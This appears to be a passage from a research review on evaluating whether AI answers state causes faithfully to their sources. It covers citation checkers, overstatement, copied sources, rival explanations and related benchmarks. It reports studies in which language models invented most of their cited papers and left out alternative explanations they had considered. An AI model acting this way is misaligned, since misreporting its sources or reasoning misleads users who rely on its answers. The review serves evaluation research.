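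They marked 3,540 new passages as unsupported or contradicted, and classed 621 of them (17.54%) as "inference stated as fact". In one example, the source discusses whether people connected with a university fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* magazine for defamation. The AI wrote that the fraternity would struggle to sue because it isn't a public figure, which reverses the source's reasoning. The original annotators had not marked this false causal link, so a checker that caught it would have lost points for a false alarm.

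Not all 621 passages are about causes, and Yu and colleagues don't say how many are. Some false causal links may also be in the largest group, "unsupported generalization", which accounts for 38.62% of the new passages. The re-annotation could also have missed errors. Where the model agreed with the original annotation, the researchers left the annotation unchanged after inspecting a sample of 70 cases, so an error missed by both would remain.

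Yu and colleagues also tested a new checker on the revised data. It rejected 92% of the answers that contained an error, and 78% of its rejections were correct. Its splitting step is meant to preserve negation, quantities, time and degrees of certainty, but causal words are not on that list. There are no separate scores for the different kinds of error, so the high overall detection rate does not show that the checker catches false causal links.

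RAGTruth is also one of nine datasets in LLM-AggreFact, a standard benchmark for checkers. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to explain its verdicts on 30,400 examples from the benchmark. They kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the official one and sorted them by type of reasoning. By far the most common type was finding a passage that directly matches the claim. Far fewer explanations involved combining several pieces of information or identifying that evidence was absent.

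None of the six kinds of reasoning is specifically about causes, though the datasets contain causal claims. One example is that a star's temperature is "determined by" its mass and energy. The document discusses how to work out a star's temperature from its light but does not mention that relationship, so Rao and Callison-Burch classify the example as absent evidence. A checker could handle every causal claim badly and still have a high score, and the results would not show this weakness.

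The true share of examples that need difficult reasoning may be somewhat higher than they found, because they discarded the fifth of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the official verdict, and those are likely to include many of the hardest. They also trained a small checker on the explanations to study its mistakes. On this benchmark, its most common mistake was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document. Checkers can easily make this mistake with false causal links. For example, almost every important word in the bridge answer appears in D1 to D5.

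### Tests from 2026

Newer tests have not necessarily filled the gap. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to plant 239 errors in answers about meetings, and its checker caught most of them. It detected 97.9% of errors that attributed a statement to the wrong speaker, 94.8% of those that reversed a claim, and 78.6% of those that changed a number. None of the error categories was causal. The closest was "fabrication", adding a detail that the transcript lacked, and the checker caught 15 of the 18 fabrications.

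General entailment scores are a poor substitute for a separate category for causal errors. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of clinical trials, entailment scores barely correlated with ratings of how many unsupported claims a summary contained (−0.058, where 0 means no relationship). The paper's explanation is that these scores measure whether a sentence is consistent with the source, and an invented detail can be consistent with it. An invented cause can be too. However, the reported statistics suggest a sample of only about 50 ratings.

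A benchmark described as "causal" may not test claims about cause and effect. *C2-Faith* (2026) tests whether model judges notice "acausal" steps in a chain of reasoning, meaning steps that do not follow from earlier ones, such as an arithmetic mistake. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers on subjects such as history and science, labels causal errors in the ordinary sense. Its definition covers a wrong cause, effect, motive or explanatory relation between facts, so researchers could use it to score checkers separately on causal errors.

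*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) comes closer to checking an answer against its documents. It tests model judges on pairs of answers, one written by a person and one with a planted error. The planted errors are of nine kinds, one of which is "causal changes." The full set has 300 records, some of which failed validation, so if the errors were divided evenly among the nine kinds, at most 33 would be causal, hardly more than Face4RAG had. Each error also replaces a claim that the source passages support. In the bridge case, that would mean changing the council's stated reason for the closure from a crack to a flood, which a judge could detect by reading D3. The link between the budget cut and the corrosion is a different kind of error, because it adds a cause where the documents give none.

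## Is the cause stated as strongly as the sources state it?

An answer can take a causal link from a source and still overstate it, presenting as established what the evidence only suggests. "Linked to", "may cause" and "causes" are different claims, and a source that makes a weaker one doesn't support a stronger one. In the bridge case, the engineer in D5 considers corrosion a possible cause of the crack, but the answer states that corrosion cracked the girder.

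### Four levels of causal claim

Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, use a scale with four levels:

| Level | Typical wording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | "lead to", "increase", "contribute to", or "can" with a causal verb | Corrosion cracked the girder. |
| Conditional causal | "may", "might", "appear to", "probably" | Corrosion may have cracked the girder. |
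| Correlational | "associated with", "linked with", "predictor" | Corrosion is associated with cracks in girders. |
| None | No relation between the two | The bridge had corrosion and a crack. |

To assign each sentence a level automatically, they trained BioBERT, a language model for biomedical text, on 3,061 example sentences. For their main study they merged the two middle levels, because earlier research had found that general readers often can't tell them apart. With the merged levels, the model had a macro-F1 of 0.89. This score combines precision and recall, counts each category equally, and has a maximum of 1.

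Merging the levels would be a mistake in the bridge case, because "corrosion may have cracked this girder" is a claim about a particular girder, while "corrosion is associated with cracks" is only about girders in general.

Researchers also draw the boundaries between levels of causal strength in different places. *Characterizing the spread of exaggerated news content over social media* (2018) describes a seven-level scale that gives "wine can cause cancer" its own level, above "might cause", while Wang and Yu count "can cause" as fully causal. The annotation guide in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) gives "Tiredness might be caused by lack of vitamin D" as an example of a causal finding, but it would count as correlational on Wang and Yu's merged scale. An evaluator therefore has to grade the source and the answer by the same rules, and the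 answer overstates the link if its level is higher.

### When the source itself overclaims

A causal claim can match its source's wording and still be unsupported if the source had no grounds for it. In an observational study, researchers record what happens to people without deciding who receives a treatment, so a difference between groups may have a cause other than the treatment. Wang and Yu ran their classifier on the conclusions of 81,132 such studies and found at least one causal claim in 31.0% of them. They had already removed conclusions that made neither a causal nor a correlational claim. With those included, the share is about 24% of the 104,508 conclusions they collected.

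Some of these claims are justified. Some researchers argue that careful methods can establish causes from observational data, and Wang and Yu did not assess the strength of each study's evidence. But less experienced authors and smaller teams used causal language more often, even after adjustment for topic, type of study and journal. The odds of a causal claim were about 1.8 times as high for teams in Italy as for teams in the United States. The quality of the evidence probably doesn't differ that much between the two countries, so some of the variation must come from writing habits.

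An evaluator can treat such sources in two ways. Suppose the union's letter had said that the budget cut caused the crack, and the AI system had answered, "According to the union, the budget cut caused the crack [D4]."

One policy is to accept this answer because it names its source and states the claim as strongly as the source does. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly told their annotators to use only the cited passage and ignore whether a claim might be true. This policy requires only the documents, but it accepts a claim that the union may have had no way of knowing, and the citation may make that claim look better founded than it is.

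The other policy is to test the source's evidence, for example by asking whether anyone at the union had examined the girder, or whether a medical study had a control group. This can expose a groundless claim, but it takes expertise, and a letter or an abstract rarely contains enough detail to judge the evidence. It also penalizes the AI system for its source's mistake, so the score no longer measures faithfulness to the source.

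It seems best to score faithfulness under the first policy and record the source's evidence separately. An answer can help by naming the type of evidence, as in "an observational study concluded that...". Models may need to be prompted to do this, since the ones Okumura tested seldom raised such doubts when a user wanted advice.

### Summaries that broaden the conclusion

The largest study of how AI summaries change the strength of research findings is about generalisation. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

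- A generic claim, such as "parental warmth is protective", which doesn't say how many people it applies to.
- A result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people in the study.
- A recommendation to act.

A conclusion with any of these features counted as generalised. Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the summaries of abstracts as in the original abstracts. The table covers the 100 medical abstracts and gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion, which was 20% for the original abstracts. The accuracy prompt was an instruction to the models not to introduce inaccuracies.

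| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The rate itself rose by less than that. If half of the summaries had generalised conclusions before, an odds ratio of 1.90 would raise the share to about 66%. The effect was large for DeepSeek, small for LLaMA 3.3, and reversed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee tried only one accuracy prompt, so another wording might work better. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

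For full articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries that experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors.

None of this measures causal overstatement directly. In one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in a group of women. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The researchers list this as a change from past to present tense, although it also turns a correlation into a cause. In another case, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated", which counts as broadening but doesn't make the claim more causal. A summary that said the healthy factors "lowered" the women's risk would have made a causal claim but might not have counted as generalised. Like an evaluator following the first policy, Peters and Chin-Yee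 took the original texts as their baseline and did not check whether the evidence justified them.

### Detecting exaggeration

Researchers have tried to detect exaggeration automatically by comparing press releases with the scientific papers they describe. *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (2021) calls this "still a very challenging task" and predicts worse results on texts that simplify the science more. Wright's thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2022), which includes the same research, reports that directly causal claims were the hardest to classify and correlational claims the easiest. This may be because a few stock phrases express most correlations, while almost any verb can express a cause ("lowers", "protects", "cracked"). The difficulty with causal claims matters because exaggerated claims are often directly causal.

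Newer models more easily detect when a claim turns a correlation into a cause, at least when given the evidence. Wang and colleagues built ForceBench, a test of 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but the passage supports only one of them, and the other goes slightly too far. For example, one passage describes taking sodium valproate during pregnancy as "associated with" a risk of disorders in the child, while the stronger claim is that it "results in" the risk.

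A model judge scored the claims in each pair separately and failed the pair if it did not score the correct claim higher. Four models from 2026 failed 47.2% of pairs when asked whether the passage supported the claim, but 24.5% when asked whether the claim was stronger than the evidence. With a prompt that listed irrelevant criteria, such as writing clarity, they failed 50.9%, so the improvement probably came from asking about strength and not just from a longer prompt.

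A tie, in which the judge gives both claims the same verdict or gives no usable answer, counts as a failure. The reported scores imply that nearly all of the remaining 24.5% were ties. Accepting both claims lets an overstatement through and rejecting both is too strict, but the two faults lower the score equally.

With the simple prompt, the judges did best on changes of relation, such as from association to causation. They had more trouble with changes of certainty, such as from "may have been" to "were". The bridge answer's overstatement is a change of certainty, because D5 already names corrosion as a possible cause and the answer only removes the doubt.

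### Verifying medical causes

A model that looks for its own evidence can make more kinds of errors. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 17 hypotheses of the form "diabetes causes renal disease". Four clinicians had judged 11 of the hypotheses supported and six unsupported. For each hypothesis a model labelled as supported, it had to supply three papers with exact quotations.

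Most models accepted all 11 supported hypotheses, but every model also accepted at least half of the unsupported ones. Six of the eight models judged 12 or 13 hypotheses correctly, only one or two more than a program that always answered yes. With six unsupported hypotheses, a single answer changes the rejection rate by 17 percentage points, so the results are weak evidence of which model is best. The prompt's instruction to imagine being a researcher "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis" may also have encouraged agreement.

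The models' evidence was less reliable than their verdicts. Across all eight models, only 103 of 369 cited papers existed. Of those, 67 supported the hypothesis and seven reported only an association. Overstatement was therefore a much smaller problem than invented papers. But several of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are now old, and according to their own output, five of the eight had not searched for documents. A system that reads real papers would cite fewer invented ones, so overstatement would make up a larger share of its errors.

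### Five articles, one report

An answer can also overstate a cause by citing five articles that all repeat the same report. Suppose a newspaper is three times as likely to blame the lorry for the crack if the lorry did cause it as if it did not, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. One article raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. For five newspapers that investigated separately, the odds multiply:

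3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243 to 1

That is a probability of more than 99%. But if four of the newspapers copied the first, they would have printed the same story whether or not it was right, so the odds stay at 3 to 1.

A citation check doesn't detect when several articles rely on the same weak source, because each article does support the claim. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models detect this when they write an answer. Each of 12 models received sets of five invented pages that all traced back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases, and the other five did so in at most 5%.

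In a further test, the researchers wrote all the pages in the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which. GPT-5.5 treated the claim as established in 4 of 100 cases when it had one origin and in 93 of 100 when it had two independent origins. GPT-4o did so in all 100 cases of each kind. Only three models (GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8) responded strongly to the citation links. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had done well in the main test, but apparently because they were reacting to how unreliable the original page sounded.

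A model can recognise that two papers come from the same trial and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical papers, where several publications often come from one trial. In three cases, GPT-5.5 always identified which of two papers came from an independent trial. But when it weighed the evidence in a separate task, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent confirmation in all 15 answers. In two other cases, supplying study identifiers and telling it to group the evidence by trial reduced this error from four answers in five to none. Two smaller models did not improve. The researchers chose these cases by hand, so the results don't show how common the error is.

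An evaluator can trace a common origin like this:

1. For each document that states the causal link, note what it relies on, such as another web page, a quotation or a news agency. Medical papers often give a trial registration number.
2. Follow these references back to a document that reports its own observations or analysis.
3. If a document names no source, compare its wording and details with those of earlier documents. Publication dates show which could have copied which.
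4. Group the documents by origin, then count and grade the origins.

The third step is the least reliable. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles for near-copies by comparing runs of five words. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared owners or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the collection it came from. Comparing runs of words caught 92% of reprints with light edits but none of 600 articles that AI models had reworded. Another test checked for people, places and organisations that the earlier report had not named, since a reporter who investigates separately tends to add some. This test distinguished AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but recognised only 17% of the real articles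 that shared a source.

Documents can also depend on each other without copying. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) measured how much papers shared authors, methods and references when they made the same claim about a drug and a gene. Two teams that use the same flawed method may agree for that reason alone.

A document that shares an origin with another can still add information. The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing medical evidence cited by Krishna and colleagues, advises reviewers to link all reports of one study but keep the useful information from each. In the bridge case, the engineer in D5 may have learned of the corrosion from the inspection in D1. If so, the two documents count as one piece of evidence that the girders were corroded, but the engineer's opinion that corrosion could have caused the crack is still new.

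## How can an evaluator tell whether rival explanations were left out?

An answer about the bridge can mislead by leaving out a rival explanation, even if it cites its sources correctly and states each cause no more strongly than they do. Suppose it says, "The council closed the bridge because its staff found a crack in a girder [D3]. An engineer considers corrosion a possible cause of the crack [D5]." Citation precision and claim coverage are both 100%. But the engineer also considered impact from the lorry possible, and a reader of this answer would have no reason to suspect it.

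Citation checks test only the sentences in an answer, so they can't detect an explanation that was left out. Leaving it out may even improve the answer's score, since an added sentence about the lorry could fail the check. DeepTRACE's measure of one-sided answers can also miss the omission. To notice a missing cause, an evaluator needs a list of the causes that the documents support.

### Making the list

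The evaluator should make the list before reading the answer, because a fluent explanation can make its rivals seem less important than they are in the documents. The steps are:

1. Choose the causal link in question. None of the documents disputes that the crack led to the closure, so the rivals here are possible causes of the crack.
2. Read the documents one at a time and write down every cause that they state or suggest. D5 gives two, corrosion and impact.
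3. Merge different descriptions of the same cause. The "impact" in D5 and the lorry in D2 make one entry. An earlier step in the same chain is not a rival, so if a document said that the budget cut had led to the corrosion, the cut would belong to the corrosion entry.
4. Grade the support for each cause on the five-grade scale, and note where the support originates. The budget cut drops out because no document connects it with the crack.
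5. Note the dates. As Finger, Cortes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Narrative Consolidation*, successive news reports of a plane crash may give different candidate causes as the facts emerge. A cause that a newspaper has since withdrawn is no longer a live rival.
6. Ask a second person to make a list independently, and compare the two.

Faulty steel might also have cracked the girder, but it doesn't belong on the list because none of the five documents suggests it.

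Let R be the listed causes other than the one the answer puts forward, and M the causes that the answer mentions as possible. Then

rival coverage = |R ∩ M| / |R|

The answer above puts forward corrosion, so R contains only the lorry and the score is 0/1. An answer that favours neither cause must mention both to score 2/2. If R is empty, the evaluator should record that there were no rivals, because awarding 100% would let easy questions raise the average. Most questions will have only a few rivals, so the score for one answer is coarse, and comparing systems takes many questions.

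The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a mention:

| What the answer does | Example | Counts as a mention? |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the rival | Nothing about a lorry or an impact | No |
| Gives the event but not as a possible cause | "A lorry struck the bridge in March." | No |
| Gives it as a possible cause | "The engineer considers an impact possible." | Yes |
| Rejects it for a reason in the documents | "The engineer's final report ruled out an impact." (if there were such a report) | Yes |
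| Rejects it for a reason not in the documents | "The lorry was too light to crack a girder." | Yes, but the reason is unsupported |

Rejecting a rival explanation is different from omitting it, because a reader who knows the answer's writer considered the lorry and dismissed it can ask why and disagree. A rejected rival therefore counts fully towards rival coverage, and the evaluator checks the reason for the rejection separately. A citation check can show whether the documents contain that reason, but not whether the reason is good.

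### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

A method that intelligence analysts use to compare explanations can help an evaluator notice missing ones. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a 1999 book. The analyst first lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different perspectives, because people are "rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities". The analyst then draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which is not necessarily the one with the most evidence for it.

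The table below for the crack leaves out D5, the engineer's report, because it is an opinion on the question the table is used to answer.

| Evidence | Corrosion alone | Lorry alone | Corrosion, then lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector found corrosion in January (D1) | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The inspector judged the bridge safe (D1) | Inconsistent? | Consistent | Consistent |
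| A lorry struck the bridge (D2) | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Staff found a crack (D3) | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The council cut the maintenance budget (D4) | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Pieces of evidence against | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

The crack fits all three explanations, so it has no "diagnosticity", Heuer's term for the power of evidence to separate hypotheses. Only one row separates the explanations, and that row is doubtful. The corrosion explanation comes last if a girder that was safe in January is unlikely to crack from corrosion by March, but all three explanations tie if it could easily do so. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of the same book, advises analysts to ask whether different assumptions would lead to different conclusions. Here they would, so the evidence doesn't settle the matter, as the engineer also concluded.

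The table shows what is wrong with some reasons for rejecting a rival explanation. Suppose an answer says, "A lorry struck the bridge, but the girders were already corroded, so corrosion caused the crack." Each fact in this answer has a source. But a lorry can crack a corroded girder as well as a sound one, so the corrosion is no reason to dismiss the lorry. Rust inside the crack on the day of the collision would be a much better reason, because it would mean the crack was older than the collision.

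Marking evidence as consistent or inconsistent loses some information, however. Under Bayes' theorem, a fact E changes the odds between two explanations like this:

new odds = old odds × P(E | corrosion) / P(E | lorry)

If corrosion cracked the girder, the bridge must have been corroded, but if the lorry did, the bridge might not have been. Suppose 40% of similar bridges are corroded. Finding corrosion then multiplies the odds in favour of the corrosion explanation by 1/0.4, or 2.5, although the table marks it as consistent with both explanations. The collision favours the lorry explanation for the same reason. The table also leaves out the prior odds, which depend on how often corrosion and lorries crack girders in general. Counting inconsistencies favours "corrosion, then lorry", because an explanation with two causes can fit almost any evidence and isn't penalised for needing both.

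### Does the method improve people's judgement?

Intelligence agencies adopted methods like this partly in response to failures such as the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. But Dhami, Belton and Mandel point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019) that there is little evidence about whether these methods work. The existing evidence is mostly discouraging.

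*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just trained in the method with analysts from the same cohort who hadn't. The researchers randomly assigned 50 analysts to the two groups, and both groups estimated the probabilities of several hypotheses. The trained group's estimates broke the rules of probability more (for example, by not adding up to 100%) and were marginally less accurate. A further analysis of the same experiment by Dhami and colleagues (2019) found that the trained group was less likely to use relevant base rates, such as how common each possibility was to begin with. The table has no place for base rates, which might explain this.

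Two other experiments tested whether the method reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that it did, but only for participants with no professional experience of analysis. Whitesmith found in 2019 that it did not reduce the bias.

Dhami, Belton and colleagues note in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024) that because analysts fill in the table one piece of evidence at a time, they are less likely to notice that some pieces depend on others. For example, five newspaper articles that copied one report would take up five rows.

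These experiments are a good reason not to treat the winning column as the right answer, but they are a weaker objection to using the table to check somebody else's explanation. They tested whether analysts judged the hypotheses better, whereas an evaluator of an AI's answer only needs to know whether a reason for rejecting a rival explanation counts against that explanation. None of the experiments tested this use, so we don't know whether the table helps with it.

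### Tables filled in by language models

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills in such a table automatically. It extracts claims, evidence and objections from a set of documents. When a user enters two or more competing claims, a language model marks whether each extracted item supports or attacks each claim. The system lists first the items that best distinguish the claims. Users can overrule a mark, or set a piece of evidence aside to see what changes.

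In one demonstration, the researchers used five public reports on rare-earth magnets, which the United States mostly imports. One claim was that the country could close its supply gap within five years, and the competing claim was that it could not. Both sides accepted much of the evidence, such as the country's reliance on China and its limited domestic production. This evidence showed that there was a gap but not whether it would close in time. An ordinary summary might have listed the same facts in support of either conclusion.

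Another demonstration concerned the 2017 shooting at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in which a former member of the US Air Force killed worshippers. He had passed a background check when he bought a rifle because the Air Force had not reported his criminal record to the FBI. The researchers imagined a lawyer for the Air Force testing the claim that this failure caused the deaths. Nearly all the evidence the system retrieved supported the claim. Only two items opposed it, both on the grounds that the gunman was responsible. The lawyer had to add another objection by hand, which was that the gunman had planned and carried out the attack himself five years after his discharge. When the lawyer set aside one source, an inspector general's report, half of the supporting evidence disappeared.

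A system that searches for evidence relevant to a claim may retrieve mostly evidence that supports it and so miss rival explanations. A table can compare only the explanations someone has entered. Vink and colleagues evaluated their system through their own demonstrations and guided walkthroughs with four experts. The results suggest that the tables are useful to look at, but they did not measure how accurately the system marked the evidence or compare it with other tools.

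### Can models propose rivals themselves?

If people are poor at thinking of possible explanations, a model might help to list them. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes HypoArena, a benchmark that tests whether models can propose explanations from an inconclusive record. Of its 988 cases, 103 come from US government investigations of transport and chemical accidents. A model rewrote each accident report to keep the timeline, readings and physical evidence but remove the official cause and any statement of contributing factors. The models being tested then proposed several explanations, with evidence for each.

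No case has a single right answer, so a model judge read two sets of explanations for the same case and chose the better one. It judged them on how well the record supported each explanation, how many distinct possibilities the set covered, and whether the set would be useful to an investigator. Zhong and colleagues turned these choices into ratings. The benchmark also includes a reference set for each case, written by a model with access to the full report. On the accident cases, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was rated higher than the reference sets, and Claude Opus 4.6 was rated just below them.

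Experts agreed closely with the judge's overall ranking of the models, but they compared answers on biomedicine, finance and social science, not accidents. The judge also scored quality, not coverage, so a set of explanations could score well while missing one that the investigators had taken seriously.

The researchers repeated the test after giving the models a library of 12 techniques to choose from, including Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. Averaged over all subjects, the change in rating ranged from a gain of 88 points for Kimi K2.5 to a loss of nearly 60 for Claude Opus 4.6. On accident investigations, 12 of the 15 models improved, with a median gain of 27 points on a scale where the ratings ran from about 1,240 to 1,700. But on biomedical cases, 13 of the 15 got worse. The biomedical task asked for one hypothesis and the accident task for several, so the techniques may help mainly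 when a model has to produce more than one explanation. The experiment can't show how much any one technique contributed.

Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' working. In several cases, a model using the techniques identified multiple plausible explanations but left most of them out of its final answer. The researchers don't report how often this happened. A model may therefore have thought of a rival explanation that is missing from its answer, so asking it to consider alternatives is not enough unless it also has to report them.

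### Settling on one explanation too early

A model may also stop looking for other explanations once it has a plausible one. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studies this in cloud computing, where one fault can set off alarms in many connected programs. Across 48,000 runs, the researchers gave six openly available models the alarms and a map of the system, and asked for the three most likely root causes.

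GPT-5 then examined 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for 16 kinds of failure. Two of these concern fixing on one hypothesis:

- Anchoring bias: the model settles on a hypothesis early and neglects the alternatives.
- Failure to update belief: the model keeps a claim after later evidence has contradicted it.

A third failure, arbitrary evidence selection, is closely related, because a model that selects evidence unsystematically can easily miss support for other explanations. When any one of these failures was present, the share of correct diagnoses was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely.

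This doesn't prove that anchoring caused the wrong answers, because a confusing fault might make a model more likely both to stick with its first idea and to be wrong. The labels seem reasonably reliable, since two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled records and agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.92). But the models were weak by current standards. The best result had the right fault in the right place among its three hypotheses in only 36% of cases on the easier system and 9% on the harder one. Stronger models may anchor less, or anchoring may affect their accuracy less.

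An evaluator can see anchoring more easily in a record of the model's work than in its answer. An answer about the bridge that names only one cause has zero rival coverage, whether the model considered the lorry but didn't mention it or never considered anything beyond the inspection report.

### Summaries of news reports that disagree

Few researchers have measured how much of the disagreement between sources a model keeps when it combines them. DiverseSumm, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in 2023, has 245 news stories with ten articles each. It tests whether a summary includes the information that differs between articles. On average, GPT-4 included less than 40% of that information. This is close to measuring whether a summary covers rival explanations, but the differences could also be about other things, such as the number of casualties or people's opinions.

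In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of models newer than GPT-4, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets, including DiverseSumm. On average, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, while those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read more smoothly. An informativeness score should fall if a summary leaves out an important disagreement, but it also falls for many other reasons. The study doesn't report how much of the disagreement in DiverseSumm the newer models covered.

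*Narrative Consolidation* suggests presenting conflicting versions side by side when the sources give no way to choose between them. The paper doesn't test this, because its data, the four Gospels' accounts of Holy Week, contain no significant factual conflicts in the arrangement it uses.

### The problem of false balance

An answer can reach 100% rival coverage by listing every cause in the documents, however weak the support. Suppose a sixth document is a newspaper reader's letter blaming the crack on an earthquake that nobody else noticed. An answer that gave the letter as much space as the engineer's report would create false balance, and might mislead readers more than one that ignored the letter. Pressure to list alternatives can also produce bad ones. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often "reached" for a second and third hypothesis because the task required three.

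A rival therefore belongs in the answer in proportion to its support. One way to build this into the score is to give each rival a weight:

weighted rival coverage = total weight of the rivals mentioned / total weight of all rivals

Suppose an answer proposes corrosion, and the evaluator gives the rival explanations weights of 3 for a lorry impact and 1 for an earthquake. An answer that mentions only the lorry scores 75%, and one that mentions only the earthquake scores 25%. Without weights, both would score 50%. The evaluator has to choose the weights before reading the answer and publish them, since others might choose differently. Alternatively, the evaluator can leave out rivals below a minimum level of support. Neither method detects an answer that gives a weak rival too much prominence, so a person still has to compare the wording with the list. The answer should mention the lorry alongside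 corrosion, because the engineer considers both possible. If the final report rules out an impact, a clause saying so is enough.

The type of evidence and the number of independent origins are better guides to setting the weights than the number of passages. In one of Vink and colleagues' demonstrations, the system assessed the claim that a redesigned cancer drug improves patients' outcomes when added to an existing treatment. It found sixteen items in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen came from studies of mice, and the one large trial in patients had found no additional benefit. A lawyer among the four experts similarly said that a supreme court ruling outweighs those of lower courts.

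*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes an output that would avoid both omission and false balance. When no explanation is strong enough to act on, the system presents the competing explanations weighted by plausibility, along with the evidence that would decide between them. How strong an explanation has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. For the bridge, the system would list corrosion and impact and add that examining the crack's surface might settle the question. The proposal depends on the weights being sensible. Its basic form rates an explanation's plausibility by how similar its text is in meaning to the observations, and experts may then adjust the rating. An explanation can rate well this way even if the observations contradict it, because a sentence saying that a lorry cracked a girder is similar to a report that the lorry did not crack it.

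### When the user asks for one account

Sometimes the user wants only one explanation. A student might ask for an account of the fall of Rome that covers economic factors only, and an answer that added military and religious causes would be worse for it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, built a benchmark called PerspectiveBench from 1,024 such questions, based on textbooks in physics, biology and history. Each question has an average of about two lines of explanation that fit the request and three that are valid but don't fit. With T as the lines of explanation that fit and A as those in the answer, the scores are

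recall = |A ∩ T| / |T|

precision = |A ∩ T| / |A|

Recall works like rival coverage, except that its list contains what the user asked for instead of every supported cause. An answer loses precision by including supported causes the user didn't ask for.

On the simplest questions, nine of the ten models had recall above 90% but precision of only 43% to 53%. They gave the account the user requested but added others. Supplying documents that covered only the requested account made little difference. GPT-5's precision rose from 44% to 49%, and GPT-4.1's fell slightly.

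These models gave too many explanations, whereas the research agents in the DeepTRACE audit often gave only one side. The difference may come from the subjects. Textbooks and many other sources cover the standard explanations of Rome's fall, so a model can reproduce them from its training data. It can't do this for a local bridge, so it has to find the lorry in the documents.

An evaluator should look at the question before applying rival coverage. If someone asks, "Explain only how corrosion could have cracked the girder," the answer can leave out the lorry, provided it doesn't claim that corrosion was the cause. If someone asks, "Why did corrosion crack the girder?", they are assuming that corrosion was the cause, which the documents leave open. They haven't told the system to ignore other causes, so it should mention the lorry and correct the assumption.

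## Does the explanation depend on the evidence, and can the model leave the cause open?

The engineer in the bridge case had not determined what cracked the girder, so an answer written in April should leave that question open. Covering rival explanations well doesn't guarantee this, because a model can mention both corrosion and the lorry and still declare one of them the cause. A model can also reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on the documents. An evidence-removal test checks for this by removing the documents that support a conclusion and seeing whether the model still draws it.

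*Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tested both abilities on real investigations. In its benchmark, Nautil (read as "not until"), a model gathers evidence piece by piece and then decides whether it has enough to close the case.

### Investigations with and without a known cause

Nautil has 731 cases from four kinds of source:

| Source | Cases | Cause determined | Cause undetermined |
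|---|---|---|---|
| Four transport and chemical safety boards | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| US aviation accident reports | 142 | 19 | 123 |
| US vehicle-defect investigations | 130 | 7 | 123 |
| Server incidents at an internet company | 319 | 259 | 60 |

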